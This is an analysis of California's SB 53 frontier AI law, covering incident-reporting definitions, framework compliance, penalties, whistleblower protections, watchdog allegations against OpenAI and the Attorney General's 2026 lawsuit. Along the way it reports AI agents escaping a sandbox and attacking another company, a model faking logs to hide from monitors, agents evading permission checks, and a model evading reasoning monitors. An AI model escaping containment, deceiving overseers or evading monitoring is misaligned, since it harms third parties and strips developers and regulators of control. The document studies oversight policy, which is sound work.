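On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 August. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defines these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

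This would cover the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would include some near misses. But it responds narrowly to OpenAI's own recent trouble, and would not cover stolen weights or a model that hid from its developer's monitors without attacking anyone else.

Arnold and Llerena propose a much broader rule. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They would also base reporting on what the government or the public could learn from an incident, for example when it involves an unexpected event, an advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of safety measures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not.

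The table compares the two main proposals with the current law.

| Event | Reportable now? | Under OpenAI's proposal? | Under Arnold and Llerena's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and copy its private data, but nobody is hurt | Only if they also deceive their developer and the other conditions hold | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | No change | Yes |
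| A model fakes its logs to hide from its developer's monitors | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No change | Yes |
| An agent skips a broken permission check to finish a routine task | Almost certainly not | No change | Possibly, if it reveals a new weakness |

Governor Newsom moved towards a broader definition in an executive order on 18 September, which asked for recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. In November he announced the resulting recommendations, which call for expanded incident reporting and for state power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The announcement does not specify which incidents developers would have to report. Kuang reports that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session.

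The head of a company that sells AI control systems objects that OpenAI's plan would burden smaller competitors, because the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). This is a reasonable concern about compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI says has been expensive, but it is much less persuasive against wider reporting, because filling in a short form costs very little.

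#### The risk of too many reports

A broad definition of a critical safety incident could bring Cal OES more reports than it can handle. If each of the five developers that appear to be covered reported 80 incidents a year, the agency would receive 400 reports. At one working day per report, the two staff in the governor's budget proposal would spend nearly the whole year on them, with almost no time left for the summaries of risks from internal use.

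Some definitions would produce far more reports. If developers had to report every time a model got around a safety filter or permission check, as Mythos 5.1 occasionally did inside Anthropic, a serious incident could easily get lost among the minor ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues therefore treat sorting incident information by urgency as one of California's main design choices, but they warn that the state must receive enough information about serious incidents.

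Arnold and Llerena would address this by varying the deadline and the amount of detail required. Developers would have to report the most severe incidents quickly. For other incidents, a developer could send a brief notice and explain the event once it was under control, or include it in a periodic report covering many incidents. They would also let an agency adjust the categories by regulation, since events that are surprising now may soon become routine.

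The summaries that large developers already send Cal OES every three months would be a convenient place to report minor incidents. A developer could list how many times its agents had evaded a control, whether that number was rising and which controls had failed. Some of these incidents would later prove important. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and a report at that point would have given the state a reason to ask how well the company was containing its agents.

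## Keeping to the framework and making no misleading statements

Two duties in section 22757.12 make a developer's safety documents enforceable. A large frontier developer must comply with its own framework, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of violating the Act in February 2026 and again in September. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but the caption of the complaint cites laws older than the Act.

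### Complying with the framework

A large developer must "implement" its framework as well as comply with it, so it has to put the promised safeguards in place. For example, if a framework promises that a monitor will watch every in-house agent, a developer that runs the monitor on only half of them has violated its framework, even if nothing goes wrong. If the monitor runs on every agent but misses an attack, the developer has probably complied.

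The statute's text in AGORA makes no exception for small or good-faith departures from the framework. If staff misread the framework and skip a required test, the company is in breach, although a minor breach should bring a smaller penalty.

It can be hard to tell which sentences in a framework are commitments. OpenAI writes much of its framework in the present tense, saying for example that models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. A lawyer would have only a weak argument that this merely describes OpenAI's practice in May 2026, because the Act defines a framework as a set of "protocols", and the duty to comply would mean little if a company could stop following them without changing the document. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" protect a developer much better than the present tense does.

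### The two bans on misleading statements

The first ban applies to every frontier developer. It covers statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models and about how the developer manages that risk. For example, a laboratory with $200 million in revenue would violate the ban if it told customers that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when its own tests had shown that it could.

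The second ban applies only to large frontier developers and covers statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. A large developer that skipped a promised test and then announced that it had completed every step would violate this ban and probably the first. The second ban is most useful for false claims about procedure, such as that the board had reviewed the latest version of the framework, which might reveal little about catastrophic risk itself.

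A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. Suppose a developer writes that ten outside experts tested its model and found no serious problems, but leaves out an eleventh who found one. If the developer had published nothing about outside testing, it would not have made a misleading statement about it, though its transparency report might be incomplete.

The Act doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important. A wrong test date would rarely be material, but a wrong test result often would be.

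The first ban applies only to statements about catastrophic risk, so it covers a company's false claim that its test environment is secure only if the environment was meant to contain a danger of that scale. This limit matters for the 2026 disputes.

#### The defence

Neither ban covers a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". The developer needs both. Suppose an executive announces that a model passed all its biological tests, when in fact it failed one:

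- If the head of testing had sent her a signed summary showing that the model passed, the defence would probably succeed.
- If she sincerely believed the model had passed but had never asked anyone, she acted in good faith but not reasonably.
- If she had the signed summary but also knew that someone had altered the results, she did not act in good faith.

The Act does not specify whose state of mind counts when a company makes a statement. A spokesperson may honestly repeat a claim that an engineer at the company knows to be false. A court could still find the statement unreasonable if the company had not tried to check with the people who knew.

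The defence depends on the circumstances when the developer made the statement, so later evidence that a model was dangerous would not make an earlier, careful assessment unlawful. Repeating the assessment after learning of that evidence would be much harder to defend.

The defence applies only to statements. A developer that breaks its framework through an honest and reasonable misreading might therefore have a defence for saying it complied, but not for failing to comply.

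### Penalties

Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document
- makes a prohibited statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project can publicise what it considers a violation by OpenAI and complain to the state.

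A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the Act but faces no penalty under this section. It might still face a lawsuit under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state sue over violations of other statutes. The Act explicitly preserves remedies under existing law.

#### What counts as one violation

The Act does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a large developer promises a biological test before every release, skips it for three models and keeps each model on sale for 90 days. The maximum penalty could be $1 million if the broken promise counts as one violation, $3 million if each untested model counts as one, or $270 million if each day that each model was on sale counts as one.

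Unlike some laws, the Act does not specify that each day of a continuing breach is a separate violation, which favours the lower figures. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that penalties could run into the millions depending on the severity and duration of a breach, but the statute mentions only severity. A court could still treat a long breach as more severe.

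Violations involving false statements are just as hard to count. If an executive makes the same false claim in a blog post and four interviews, a court could find one violation or five. Courts applying California's consumer protection laws decide how to count violations case by case, and they have sometimes counted one for each misleading communication or for each person it reached.

The number of violations determines whether the penalty is large enough to matter. A large frontier developer, by definition, has annual revenue above $500 million together with its affiliates, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Delaying a major release to run a missing test could easily cost more.

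### How employees can reveal a breach

The people who were supposed to run a promised test can tell whether the developer ran it, even though outsiders often cannot. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code protects covered employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the Act. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not list journalists, watchdog groups or Cal OES. California's general whistleblower law still applies and also protects employees whose jobs are unrelated to safety.

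Suppose a framework requires five tests, the team runs only three, and the system card says the developer "completed its testing process". An engineer who knows this could send the Attorney General the test schedule as evidence that the developer did not follow its framework and made a misleading statement. A contract that stopped her from doing so would violate the Act.

If the company retaliated, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to it. The company would then have to prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have treated her the same way anyway. If she wins, a court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

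She could instead use the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director a report accuses. Sharing her report would also weaken the company's defence for later statements, because directors who have read that two tests were missing can hardly claim in good faith that the company ran all five.

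### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

#### What OpenAI had promised and what it published

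OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy models that reach a High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The dispute was about which safeguards this required for OpenAI's own use of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post summarising the document, concluded that a High cyber rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The post mentions no further condition on how autonomous the model must be.

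OpenAI added such a condition in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the safeguards. It had meant that they were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

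The company also disclosed that its system for monitoring the model in-house reviewed activity only after the event, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. If the framework did require such safeguards, this admission would be some of the best evidence that OpenAI had not put them in place.

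#### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the Act. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

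The rest of the card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to.

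OpenAI was also more cautious about cyber than about autonomy. It rated the model High for cyber because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but for autonomy it relied on the lack of evidence so far that the model had the ability. The Midas Project made a similar objection, arguing that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

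#### What a court would have to decide

A court would first have to find that the Preparedness Framework was binding in February, since OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. This should not be difficult, because the Act already required OpenAI to have a framework, and in the replies Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework required, not whether it applied.

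The harder problem is what the words meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the text ambiguous. Any intention OpenAI had not published should carry little weight, because the Act requires a public framework so that outsiders can hold a company to it. But a court might hesitate to penalise a company for following one reasonable reading of an unclear sentence. OpenAI's position would be much stronger if it could produce documents showing that its staff read the sentence this way before rating the model High.

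If the note changed the framework rather than clarifying it, OpenAI could not rely on the change for a release it had already made under the old wording. It would also have had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI's reading was correct all along, the court would have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, or perhaps only whether OpenAI had reasonably concluded that it did not.

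On the public evidence, the Midas Project's case was plausible but not conclusive. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The issue came up again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) recalled the February dispute and questioned whether OpenAI had the same safeguards in place. The attack shows why safeguards for in-house models matter, though it involved later models and so does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

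### The allegation about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The Midas Project's second accusation concerned the new Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any major model released since it adopted the framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the Act at least three times during the year.

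#### What the framework promises

OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. This wording is more guarded than Forlini's description of the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of four risk categories. OpenAI also never explicitly promises to publish the tier that a model has reached.

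The best argument that the framework makes such a promise comes from its section on model reporting. OpenAI writes there that it documents the "results" of its risk assessments in what the Act calls transparency reports, and publishes details in system cards or "other reporting" at launch. A reader could reasonably expect the results to include the tier, since the tiers are the framework's main scale.

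OpenAI did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework. The table shows how far a reader could work out the missing tiers from OpenAI's published material on Astra.

| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | What OpenAI published about Astra | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | A "critical" rating under the Preparedness Framework | Probably Tier 3 |
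| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Three, which mainly concern biological and chemical threats | Evaluations under the Preparedness Framework | Perhaps a tier for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet; the approach is "exploratory" | No tier | There was no tier to publish |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Findings on whether the model could evade monitors | Unclear |

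For cyber, the missing tier is mostly a matter of labeling. The definition of Tier 2 closely follows the definition of "High" in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and both Tier 3 and "critical" describe models that can carry out advanced attacks on their own, so an informed reader can convert one rating into the other.

That does not work for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for this category, though it does cover AI self-improvement, which is part of that category. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* disclosed that models of this class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitor. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

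These findings are relevant to the tiers but do not show which one applies. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", while monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion by a Tier 3 model. Readers who learn that Astra could evade a monitor when told to would not know whether OpenAI considered this reliable evasion or had decided on a tier at all.

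#### OpenAI's reply and the remaining legal questions

OpenAI repeated that it was confident it had complied with the Act and that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. This does not answer the allegation, because the Act obliges OpenAI to comply with the newer document, however much the company relies on the Preparedness Framework for daily decisions.

A court would have to find out whether OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework before each release. If it did, the Act required OpenAI to summarise the assessment and its results in the transparency report, whether or not it had promised in the framework to publish a tier. If it did not, OpenAI would have to explain why the evaluations its framework describes were unnecessary.

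OpenAI has some good responses. It could argue that its published findings on monitor evasion were the summary, since the Act prescribes no headings and the framework allows for "other reporting". It could also argue that assigning an exploratory tier was not yet "practicable". The court would then have to decide how much a developer can leave out and still have published a summary.

An internal report recording the tiers would help show that OpenAI had followed its assessment process, but it would not satisfy the duty to publish the results.

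For loss of control, this allegation is stronger than the first, but for the other categories it is much weaker. Astra's loss-of-control tier was also the one the public most needed to know, because OpenAI released the model less than two months after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Even if the Midas Project is right, the number of violations is uncertain. A court could count one violation for each of the three releases, for a maximum of $3 million. If it counted each missing tier in the three categories that have them, the maximum would be $9 million. It could also decide that the GPT-5.6 preview and the later release were the same model and needed only one report.

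### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

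The complaint concerns the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but that it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that it could not contain the models. The alleged conduct resembles breaches of both of the Act's duties, but no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

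The Attorney General issued subpoenas during an investigation that preceded the lawsuit. The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) gives this alleged obstruction as much prominence as the lack of safeguards. The dispute over the subpoenas also shows how hard it can be to prove a breach. The Act gives the Attorney General no special power to inspect a developer's records, and a company's internal test logs may be the only proof of whether it followed its framework.

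#### The laws the suit relies on

The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials stop a public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53, and the introduction refers only to "violations of California law".

The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the Attorney General can allege a violation of SB 53 as part of an unfair competition claim without naming SB 53 in the caption. The caption and introduction therefore don't show whether the detailed claims rely on it.

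One possible reason the Attorney General put the older laws first is that they offer more remedies. The Act provides only for civil penalties, whereas this suit also seeks an injunction and abatement, a court order to remove a hazard. A judge could use these to make OpenAI change how it tests models.

The older laws also avoid some of the Act's limits. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments may not have been statements about catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Under the unfair competition law, the state can generally win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company made it in good faith. The suit also does not depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident, which would have been awkward for the state to claim because a Cal OES official had testified that the attack was not reportable.

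Penalties are harder to compare. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the Act allows up to $1 million. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 under the unfair competition law and $80 million under the Act. But if it counted each person OpenAI misled as one violation, the maximum under the unfair competition law would reach $1 billion with 400,000 people.

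Finally, courts have interpreted the unfair competition and nuisance laws for decades, but nobody knows how they will read the Act. Courts would still have to extend nuisance law to cover AI testing, since it has traditionally applied to hazards such as pollution. The Attorney General will need to show a danger that continues after the attack, which may be why the complaint emphasises the other incidents.

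#### Whether the Act could have supported a case

OpenAI's framework was already in force when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so a claim under the Act was possible. In the framework's security section, OpenAI writes that it continuously monitors its environments and that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. The complaint alleges that agents had escaped and that OpenAI missed or ignored the signs for weeks.

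OpenAI could respond that those sentences are about protecting model weights, and that it did use a sandbox, even if the sandbox failed. It could also argue that its framework covers internal models only "in some cases". These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on facts that only OpenAI has, such as which connections the test environment allowed and who was monitoring it. If the lawsuit forces OpenAI to disclose those facts, the Attorney General could ask to add claims under the Act.

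#### What has happened since

OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). Such improvements could reduce the need for an injunction, but they do not answer the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading. Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

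He repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). There was no public sign of a ruling by early December.

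## What the Act leaves for developers to decide

A large frontier developer must keep the promises in its framework, but it decides most of what to promise. The Act does not specify how much danger is acceptable or what a company must do about a dangerous model. The table lists the six main omissions, each with the closest provision from AGORA's copy of the statute.

| What the Act does not do | Nearest provision |
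|---|---|
| Name a test | Section 22757.12(a)(2): the developer describes how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds |
| Set a limit on risk | The same paragraph, which leaves the thresholds to the developer |
| Require a particular mitigation | Section 22757.12(a)(3): the developer describes how it approaches applying mitigations |
| Forbid a deployment | The text is silent. Under section 22757.12(a)(4), the developer describes how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy |
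| Require an outside audit | The text is silent. Under section 22757.12(a)(5), the developer describes its approach to using third parties |
| Let an agency approve or stop a model | The text is silent. Cal OES receives reports under section 22757.13, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties under section 22757.15 |

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out one consequence of these omissions. If a company discovered that a model already on sale posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Act would not require it to reduce that risk. The company would have to act only if its own framework committed it to doing so. (Other laws might still give it a reason to act, since people injured by the model could sue for negligence.)

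The Legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. But findings only explain a law's purpose, so the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under the Act for carelessness alone.

### How the Legislature chose disclosure over requirements

Legislators could have drawn on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. It would also have required the operators of large computing clusters to check whether their customers intended to train a covered model.

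The next table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53. It draws on the July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the California Legislature's digest of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm | Describe testing procedures "in specific detail" | Describe the approach to assessing thresholds |
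| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down completely, from before training begins | Disclose whether prompt shutdown is possible | Not mentioned |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |

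SB 1047's penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the penalties could have reached $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat offence.

The committee's staff wrote in July that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" but requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests the staff thought a developer could say it does not manage them. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this freedom as a strength. In its letter of support, it described the requirements as minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

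#### The audit that the Legislature dropped

The committee's proposed section 22757.16 would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the developer's safety protocol, and any part of the protocol too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had followed it. The audit team would have needed someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in model safety. The Attorney General would have received a summary within 30 days.

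The committee's staff compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They acknowledged that few qualified AI auditors existed and chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. They also argued that a legal requirement would help create that industry, because companies would otherwise have little reason to pay for audits.

Even this audit would have checked a developer only against its own protocol, so a company with very low standards could have passed. But the audit would have made those standards harder to disguise with vague language.

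The September amendments removed the audit requirement. By then the bill had also lost its requirements that developers publish the reasoning behind each release and notify the state when a model first crossed one of their own thresholds. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

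### Two developers that both comply

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, have trained equally capable models. Both run the same test, in which people with no biology training try to plan the production of a known pathogen. 10% of them succeed without a model, and 40% succeed with either company's model.

Alder's framework sets the threshold at a rise of 10 percentage points, which its model has crossed. Under the framework, Alder must put filters on biological questions, have two outside laboratories try to defeat the filters, and get approval from a safety committee that the chief executive can't overrule. Alder delays the release for three months while it does this.

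Birch's threshold is a rise of 50 points. Its model has not crossed that threshold, so the framework requires no safeguards for it. Birch writes that it considers using outside assessors for each model and has so far preferred its own staff. The chief executive approves the release the next day.

Both companies have complied with the Act if they followed their frameworks, published honest transparency reports on time and sent Cal OES their summaries. The state cannot order Birch to lower its threshold or add a filter. If Birch's model had crossed the threshold, its framework could still have allowed the chief executive to release the model after "weighing the benefits against the risks".

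Birch must disclose some of this. It has to describe in its framework how it sets thresholds and summarise the test results in its report, so a careful reader could discover that it tolerates far more risk than Alder. Customers or insurers might then avoid Birch, but the Act does not require them to.

#### How much a developer can leave undone

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could comply with SB 53 by writing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This probably overstates the freedom the Act gives developers, because a framework must describe how the developer approaches "applying mitigations" and "instituting internal governance practices", and a company that does neither has no approach to describe.

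But a slightly modified version of the objection holds. A company that ran one easy test a year and applied one weak filter would have something to describe, and the Act contains no standard by which a court could find those measures inadequate.

### Why a published promise can be a liability

Developers choose their commitments, but they must keep them once they publish them. Suppose Alder releases its model when only one of its two outside laboratories has finished testing, because the other is behind schedule. Alder has violated its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while Birch owes nothing because it never promised outside testing, even though Alder's model is much better protected.

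The Act can therefore reward vague wording, and the dropped audit was the only proposed check aimed directly at it.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies raised a related concern in their 2025 letter, reprinted in the committee's July analysis. They argued that a developer should not have to keep using a mitigation just because it is in a published protocol, if a better one becomes available. The Act mostly meets this concern by letting developers revise their frameworks. A developer can also commit to a result instead of a method, for example by promising that its filters will block at least 99% of a set of dangerous questions. It could then replace the filters without changing the framework, and outsiders could still hold it to a precise promise.

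### The case for discretion

One argument for leaving decisions to developers is that detailed rules quickly become outdated. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". If a 2025 law had required developers to test models on METR's hardest software tasks, those tasks would have been too easy for Mythos 5 by June 2026.

This is a good reason to keep named tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to omit general duties, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because their wording can stay the same as tests improve. The drawback of a general duty is that a developer might not learn what "unreasonable" means until a court rules on a model it has already released. Chamber of Progress, which found even SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk too vague, warned that ambiguity could penalise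 developers who were acting responsibly.

Developers also know their models best. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the Working Group's report that AI laboratories have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", but they concluded that developers alone could not fully understand the technology's risks. Outside evaluators can bring more people, more varied expertise and independence from the company. The report's argument therefore supports letting developers design many of their own tests, but not making them the only judges of the results.

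A third argument is that lighter rules protect small companies. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wrote in a 2025 letter to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". This is a reason to exempt small companies, as the Act already does for most duties, but not a reason to let large companies choose their own safety standards.

Some supporters of disclosure also expect competition to raise standards. If Birch's customers can see that Alder is more careful, Birch may have to improve. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that disclosure combined with outside verification would lead to such a "race to the top". But under the Act, a rival can't easily tell whether Alder does what it promises, so Alder may gain little from its extra care.

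In *California's AI Contradiction*, the think tank R Street argues more broadly against prescriptive rules. It contrasts Newsom's insistence in 2024 on "empirical evidence and science" with an executive order he signed about 18 months later, which it considers strict and poorly supported by analysis. R Street's demand for evidence is reasonable, but there is more evidence now than in 2024. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents showed that several leading developers could not reliably contain their own models.

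### The case against discretion

Americans for Responsible Innovation published the most direct criticism in November 2025. It called SB 53 a good first step but an inadequate model for a federal law, and said the Act lacks verification, standards, a way to update the law and emergency powers. The objection about updating applies mainly to Congress, since the group accepts that California's Legislature can amend a state law fairly easily, but the other three also apply to California.

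The group argued that the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to detect violations, and so would probably catch only egregious ones. Whistleblowers can reveal a skipped test only if they are willing to risk their careers. The disputes over OpenAI's frameworks in 2026 depended largely on internal facts that no outsider could check.

The group preferred the standards in the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature first passed. That bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In the invented case above, a court applying this rule could have asked whether Birch's threshold of 50 points was reasonable, whereas under California's Act it could ask only whether Birch had followed the threshold.

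The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting, based on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. This would address much of the concern that rules will become outdated, because an agency can revise a technical standard without new legislation. The agency would need far more expertise than the two positions the governor proposed for Cal OES would provide.

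The Act's omission of emergency powers is the hardest to defend. Suppose Birch's model starts attacking hospitals and Birch refuses to switch it off. Birch may have to tell an authority within 24 hours, but the Act gives that authority no power to intervene. The Attorney General could ask a court for an urgent order under older law, such as public nuisance. That might work within days, but an automated attack could do most of its damage within hours.

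The state would use such a power only after a developer had failed to act, so developers' expertise is no reason to deny the state that power. A better objection is that officials might misjudge a technical problem and shut down a service that millions of people rely on. The power should therefore be narrow, and a court should review its use quickly.

### Moves to narrow discretion in 2026

Several people who had resisted stricter rules changed their position after the summer's incidents. As of early December 2026, however, none of the new measures required frontier developers in California to undergo an outside audit or adopt a particular safeguard.

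| Measure | Status | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Law, signed in September | Sets up a framework for independent verification organisations |
| AB 1405 | Law, signed in September | Sets up a registry and standards for AI auditors |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force since 18 September | None directly, because it instructs state agencies |
| OpenAI's August request | A company's proposal | Would require monitoring and stronger security during development |
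| The state's November recommendations | Proposals for legislation | Would require baseline standards, outside oversight and the ability to shut models down |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | A bill, introduced on 7 December | Would put outside auditors in major AI companies |

#### The new audit laws

SB 813, by Senator McNerney, deals with organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported the signing on 11 September. The governor's office called the legislation the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent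 audits, assessments*.

That headline is misleading for frontier developers. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* notes that the laws do not yet require an audit of any model, and that the registry need not be fully running until 1 January 2029. An early version of AB 1405, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws. SB 53 requires no audit, so those standards would not apply to anything done under it unless the Legislature amended it to require one.

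The laws still matter because the audit requirement, which was later dropped, had been delayed until 2030 mainly due to a shortage of qualified auditors. If the registry works, that reason for delay will become much weaker.

New York's RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in at least one respect, giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed also required outside audits, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Illinois legislators had introduced a bill by November 2025 that would require outside audits.

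#### OpenAI's request and the governor's order

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. Its proposal would require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Monitoring, which is currently optional, would become the first specific safeguard in the Act.

OpenAI had already begun paying for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so requiring them of everyone would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, the chief executive who warned of a "moat" around established companies, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such protections might be necessary as models advance.

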